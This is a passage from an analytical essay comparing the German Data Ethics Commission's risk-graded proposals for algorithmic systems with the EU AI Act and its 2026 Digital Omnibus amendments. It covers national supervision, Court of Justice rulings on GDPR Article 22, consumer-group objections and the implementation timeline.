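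In a statement for the Bundestag's hearing in March 2026, Kilian (2026) reported considerable uncertainty among European technology companies about how to apply the AI Act, and treated staffing as one of the deciding factors. Mittelstand Cafe reported that the association of Germany's technical inspection companies (TÜV-Verband) welcomed the pooling of supervision but called for the agency to build effective procedures quickly. Nobody could know in advance whether 43 posts would be enough, because that depends on how often other authorities ask for help.

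### How closely the law follows the recommendations

The new centre closely resembles the one in Recommendation 56. It offers expertise on request and leaves decisions to the responsible authority, which meets two of Roth-Isigkeit's three conditions. Section 5 omits the third, a duty to give reasons that officials can follow, although a sensible centre would give such reasons anyway.

The centre differs from the Data Ethics Commission's proposal in two important ways. It deals with AI systems, whereas the Data Ethics Commission wanted help with algorithmic systems of every kind. BaFin could not rely on section 5 if the suspect credit model were a simple formula outside the AI Act's definition of an AI system. The centre also belongs to an authority that has its own cases to decide. This gives its staff practical experience, but the authority may be tempted to put its own cases first when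 specialists are scarce.

The match with Recommendation 55 is weaker. Supervision of finance, product safety and the media follows it closely, but the Federal Network Agency also supervises many systems that no existing authority covered, such as software that private employers use to select job applicants. The agency has no long experience of recruitment, so the main argument for sectoral supervision does not apply there. The recommendation did allow new structures where necessary, and a separate authority for hiring software would have been expensive. Even so, the agency will need outside knowledge of working life as much as technical skill.

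The law requires the government to review the structure by the end of January 2028 and again by the end of July 2029. The second review must consider whether the authorities think they have enough money, equipment and staff, and how well they work with the centre.

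## The proposed EU regulation compared with the AI Act

The Data Ethics Commission wanted its five levels written into EU law. The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, also grades systems by risk. But it covers fewer systems, relies mainly on fixed lists and lets most developers check their own products.

### The Regulation on Algorithmic Systems

Under Recommendation 43, a new EU Regulation on Algorithmic Systems (EU-ASR) would set general rules for all sectors. According to the BfDI summary, it would cover the admissibility and design of systems, transparency, the rights of affected people, technical and organisational safeguards, and supervision. EU and national laws for particular sectors would add detail, also based on criticality. For example, the general law might require a check before a hospital uses a Level 3 diagnostic program, while a medical law might specify the clinical evidence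 required.

An EU regulation applies directly in every member state, so companies would not face 27 different versions of the rules. The consumer federation vzbv also hoped that the regulation would apply to anyone selling into the EU and so become an international standard, as the GDPR nearly had.

Recommendation 44 explains why the GDPR was not enough. The GDPR protects personal data, but an algorithmic system can do harm without processing any. A warehouse robot can break a worker's arm, and prices set by district can discriminate. The Data Ethics Commission also thought that rules for algorithms might need to be more flexible than data protection law and more closely adapted to risk. It left the boundary between the two laws to be debated during drafting.

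The AI Act mostly applies alongside the GDPR. A bank that scores loan applicants with AI has to comply with the GDPR because it processes personal data, and with the AI Act because credit scoring is a high-risk use. This avoids gaps but creates some duplicate work.

### Article 22 and the Court of Justice

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects, unless the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or covered by explicit consent. In Recommendation 52, the Data Ethics Commission proposed first clarifying the article, then extending the protection to cover algorithm-based and algorithm-driven decisions, and replacing the prohibition with safeguards adapted to risk.

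Grading safeguards by risk addresses a weakness in prohibiting solely automated decisions, which is that a clerk's signature can be enough to avoid the prohibition, however harmful the decision. But an applicant can invoke a prohibition without knowing how risky the system is. Graded safeguards are only as good as the grading, and the Data Ethics Commission left the details of the grading to the legislator.

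The EU Court of Justice has since closed part of the gap without any change to the text. In December 2023 it ruled on a case in which a lender had refused a woman a loan after a negative report from SCHUFA, a German credit bureau. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a score and that the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the bureau would not have to explain the score because it had made no decision, and the lender could not explain it because it did not know how the bureau had calculated it.

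Many algorithm-driven decisions therefore now fall under Article 22. The article probably still does not cover a decision in which a bank treats the score as one piece of evidence among several, so the ruling does not give algorithm-based decisions the protection that the Data Ethics Commission wanted. The court also widened the prohibition that the Data Ethics Commission had hoped to replace.

A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. In February 2025 the court ruled that she was entitled to an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might help. If the company claims a trade secret, it must give the information to the authority or court, which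 then weighs both sides' interests.

This comes close to the individual explanation in Recommendation 47. It is also an answer to Bitkom's question about trade secrets, at least for individual requests.

### From the White Paper to the AI Act

In February 2020 the European Commission published a White Paper on AI. The paper mentioned the Data Ethics Commission's five levels among national initiatives but did not adopt them. It proposed a single high-risk class for applications where both the sector and the use carried significant risks. Some uses, such as recruitment, would count as high-risk in any sector. Other applications could carry a voluntary label.

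The German government asked for somewhat finer grading in its response. According to vzbv, however, the government was as cautious as the European Commission about binding transparency rules and did not push firmly for a wider scope.

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), the proposal distinguished unacceptable, high and limited risk, and the Council and the Parliament then added a chapter on general-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots. The Act appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 12 July 2024 and entered into force on 1 August.

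It is uncertain how much of this came from the Data Ethics Commission. Wendehorst said in January 2024 that EU lawmakers had drawn on its theoretical concepts, including the criticality pyramid. She thought the overwhelming majority of its recommendations had become policy in some form, mostly through the EU. But she co-chaired the commission and so has an interest in its success, and her slides cite no document or official in support.

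The White Paper is better evidence, because it shows that the European Commission knew about the five-level model 14 months before it proposed the Act. One of the European Commission's advisers, Paul Nemitz, was also a member of the Data Ethics Commission. This does not show that the European Commission used the model, and the White Paper favoured a simpler one.

The AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, much as the Opinion defines criticality. This is weak evidence that the Act drew on the Opinion, because safety engineers have long used the same definition. The Act's rules for high-risk systems come largely from EU product safety law, with its conformity assessments and CE marks. The Opinion probably helped make a graded system with bans at the top acceptable to EU policymakers, but most of the detailed rules came from elsewhere.

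### The two models side by side

The right-hand column includes the amendments of July 2026, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Some of its rules do not apply yet.

| | Data Ethics Commission | AI Act as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Object | Algorithmic systems of every kind | AI systems and general-purpose AI models |
| Risk classes | Five, based on general criteria | Four, based mainly on lists of uses and products |
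| Labelling | From Level 2, and wherever people could mistake a machine for a human | Chatbots, synthetic content, emotion recognition and biometric categorisation; notice to people affected by listed high-risk systems |
| Explanation | General information; individual reasons in certain cases | Explanation of significant decisions based on most listed high-risk systems |
| Risk assessment | Published from Level 2 | Risk management for high-risk systems; some users also assess fundamental rights; no general duty to publish |
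| Documentation | Data sets and models; logs for sensitive applications | Technical documentation and logs for high-risk systems |
| Check before use | Possible approval or preliminary check from Level 3 | Mostly self-assessment; outside assessors for some biometric systems and products |
| Continuous oversight | Possible live interface at Level 4 | Monitoring by the provider; access for authorities on request |
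| Bans | Systems with an untenable potential for harm | Nine listed practices |
| Military use | Autonomous weapons as a Level 5 example | Exempt if exclusively military |
| General-purpose models | No separate rules | Separate duties, stricter for models with systemic risk |

*AI Act*, the European Commission's official overview, lists four risk levels (unacceptable, high, limited, and minimal or no risk) and nine bans. The high-risk class roughly combines Levels 3 and 4 of the German Data Ethics Commission's scheme.

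The Act's definition of an AI system is narrower than the Opinion's category of algorithmic systems. Under the amended text, set out in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an AI system must infer from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. A scoring formula that only follows rules written by people may therefore fall outside the definition.

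The AI Act also places most duties on the provider, who develops the system or sells it under its own name, and fewer on the deployer, who uses it, whereas the Data Ethics Commission placed most of them on the operator, who uses the system. The Act's approach helps a small shop that could not document a supplier's model. But a provider knows less than a deployer about the setting in which the system will be used, which the Data Ethics Commission thought was essential to judging the harm.

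#### Lists instead of criteria

The AI Act classifies a system as high-risk if it is a certain type of regulated product, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an outside safety assessment. A system is also generally high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including education, employment, essential services and law enforcement. A provider can claim an exemption for a listed system that poses no significant risk, for example because it only performs a preparatory task, but not if the system profiles people.

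Lists give companies much of the certainty that Bitkom found lacking in the Opinion. A developer of software for sorting job applications can look up the software's risk class without estimating the probability of harm. But lists don't cover harmful uses that nobody has added. The umbrella shop from the earlier example would never become high-risk under the AI Act, even if it personalised its prices and dominated the market. Since 2022, EU consumer law has required online traders to tell customers when automated decision-making has personalised a price, but this is far less than the publication and live oversight that Level 4 could require.

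The European Commission can add uses to Annex III under criteria that resemble the Opinion's, including the number of people affected, the imbalance of power and how easily an outcome can be reversed. But a new use must belong to one of the eight existing areas. Essential services are one of these areas, but umbrellas are unlikely to count as an essential service.

#### Checks before use

The largest difference is that the Data Ethics Commission favoured licences or preliminary checks, while the AI Act lets companies that develop hiring or credit scoring software assess it themselves. The recitals of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, confirm that among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems currently involve outside assessors. Even providers of biometric systems can often avoid this by following harmonised standards.

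Self-assessment is quicker and does not require an authority to examine thousands of products. But if a provider misjudges its own hiring software, the mistake may go unnoticed until the software has rejected many applicants. A preliminary check could catch some of these errors if the authority had enough specialists.

The Act is stricter about live facial recognition by the police in public places. It prohibits this except for a few purposes, such as finding a kidnapping victim, and a court or independent authority must authorise each use in advance. In an emergency, the police may start without authorisation if they apply for it within 24 hours. The authorisation is closer to a search warrant than to a product licence because it covers one operation rather than the whole system.

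#### Weapons and general-purpose models

vzbv gave certain autonomous weapons as an example of what the Data Ethics Commission would ban. The AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it cannot ban them. The EU-ASR would probably have faced the same problem, because the EU treaties leave national security to the member states. A ban on such weapons would need national law or an international treaty.

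The Opinion, published three years before ChatGPT's release, does not cover general-purpose models. It grades each application in its setting, but one language model can write poems, screen job applicants and help an attacker find a weakness in a power grid's software. Grading each use would miss dangers that come from the model's own abilities. The AI Act therefore requires providers of such models to document them, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for complying with copyright law. Providers of the most capable models must also evaluate and reduce systemic risks. Wendehorst acknowledged the problem in her 2024 slides by adding a separate "generality" risk.

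### What happened to vzbv's objections

In October 2021, vzbv compared the European Commission's proposal with the recommendations and concluded that it fell well short of them. The federation was defending recommendations it had helped to write, but its objections were specific enough to check against the final Act.

It considered the bans in the proposed AI Act far too narrow. They covered manipulation, the exploitation of vulnerable people, social scoring by public authorities and live biometric identification by the police. The final Act largely met this objection by extending the ban on social scoring to companies and adding bans on, among other things, emotion recognition at work and in schools and the untargeted scraping of facial images.

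vzbv also thought that the high-risk class neglected economic harm to consumers, and gave the example of insurers using AI as a lie detector. Legislators added risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance to Annex III, as well as emotion recognition generally. The Act's definition of emotion recognition includes inferring people's intentions from biometric data. A lie detector that analyses a caller's voice would probably be high-risk, but one that analyses only the wording of a written claim might not be. Most other pricing and marketing systems remain outside the class.

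The AI Act partly meets the Data Ethics Commission's demands on transparency. The Act as first proposed required labels in only three areas and gave consumers no right to an explanation. Under the final Act, deployers must tell people when they use a system listed in Annex III to make or support decisions about them. Article 86 adds a right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Both rules cover decisions that a human formally takes, so they partly implement Recommendation 52 without changing Article 22 of the GDPR.

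The Act does much less to meet the call for published risk assessments. Public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and users of AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance must assess the effects on fundamental rights. They send the results to the authority, and most public bodies also enter a summary in an EU database. A rejected borrower still cannot read the bank's assessment, so the separate error rates for men and women that the Data Ethics Commission wanted published would usually stay unpublished.

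vzbv's complaint that many high-risk systems would escape independent control before use also remains valid, because the final Act kept self-assessment for most of Annex III.

### The position in December 2026

| Date | Rules that apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans; AI literacy |
| 2 August 2025 | General-purpose models; national and EU governance |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency rules; start of enforcement for the rules already in force |
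| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI for sexual deepfakes and child abuse material; marking of synthetic content by older systems |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk systems in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk systems in regulated products |

The dates come from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for Annex III by 16 months and those for products by a year, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. European standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the harmonised standards, on quality management, according to European Parliament Research.

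A high-risk system already on the market when the rules begin to apply is exempt until its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A developer could therefore release hiring software in November 2027 and sell it unchanged for years. The exemption is odd for a law about risk, since an old system can do as much harm as a new one.

The amendments also reduced some duties. Smaller companies may use a simplified form for technical documentation. Employers must still support AI literacy among staff, but they no longer have to ensure a sufficient level of it. Deployers may refer to their data protection assessment when they assess fundamental rights, which removes some duplication between the two laws.

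Machinery will move to its own sectoral law, and the European Commission must add equivalent AI requirements to that law by August 2028. This resembles Recommendation 43's division between general and sectoral rules, but the Data Ethics Commission wanted the sectoral rules to add detail to the general law, and here they largely replace it.

Supervision has become more centralised. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, now has sole responsibility for AI in very large online platforms and search engines. It also has sole responsibility for AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, with exceptions for areas such as finance and policing. The largest technology companies will therefore often answer to the AI Office rather than to the national sectoral authorities that the Data Ethics Commission preferred. National authorities still supervise an independent employer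 that uses such a system.

Unlike the delays, the new ban on sexual deepfakes makes the AI Act stricter. It covers systems designed to produce them, and also systems that can foreseeably produce them if the provider has not taken reasonable precautions. Whether an image generator is legal can therefore depend on its safeguards. This fits the Data Ethics Commission's idea of judging the whole sociotechnical system.

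Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, called the amendments more cosmetic than real and argued that the EU had mainly gained time. She objects that the Act overregulates high-risk AI, the opposite of vzbv's complaint. She is right that the main requirements for such systems have survived. But the delay affects people whom these systems assess, because someone rejected by hiring software in December 2026 cannot yet rely on the Act's requirements for data quality or human oversight. The right to an explanation is not formally postponed, but it depends on a high-risk classification that does not apply until December 2027.

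Until then, the GDPR remains the main protection against unfair automated decisions. The Digital Omnibus on AI did not change Article 22 of the GDPR, but the European Commission proposed a new version of the article in a separate bill in November 2025. The new version would replace the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a list of conditions under which they are allowed. A company could rely on the exception for contracts even if a human could have made the decision. This would loosen the prohibition, as the Data Ethics Commission wanted, but would not add the graded safeguards meant to replace it.
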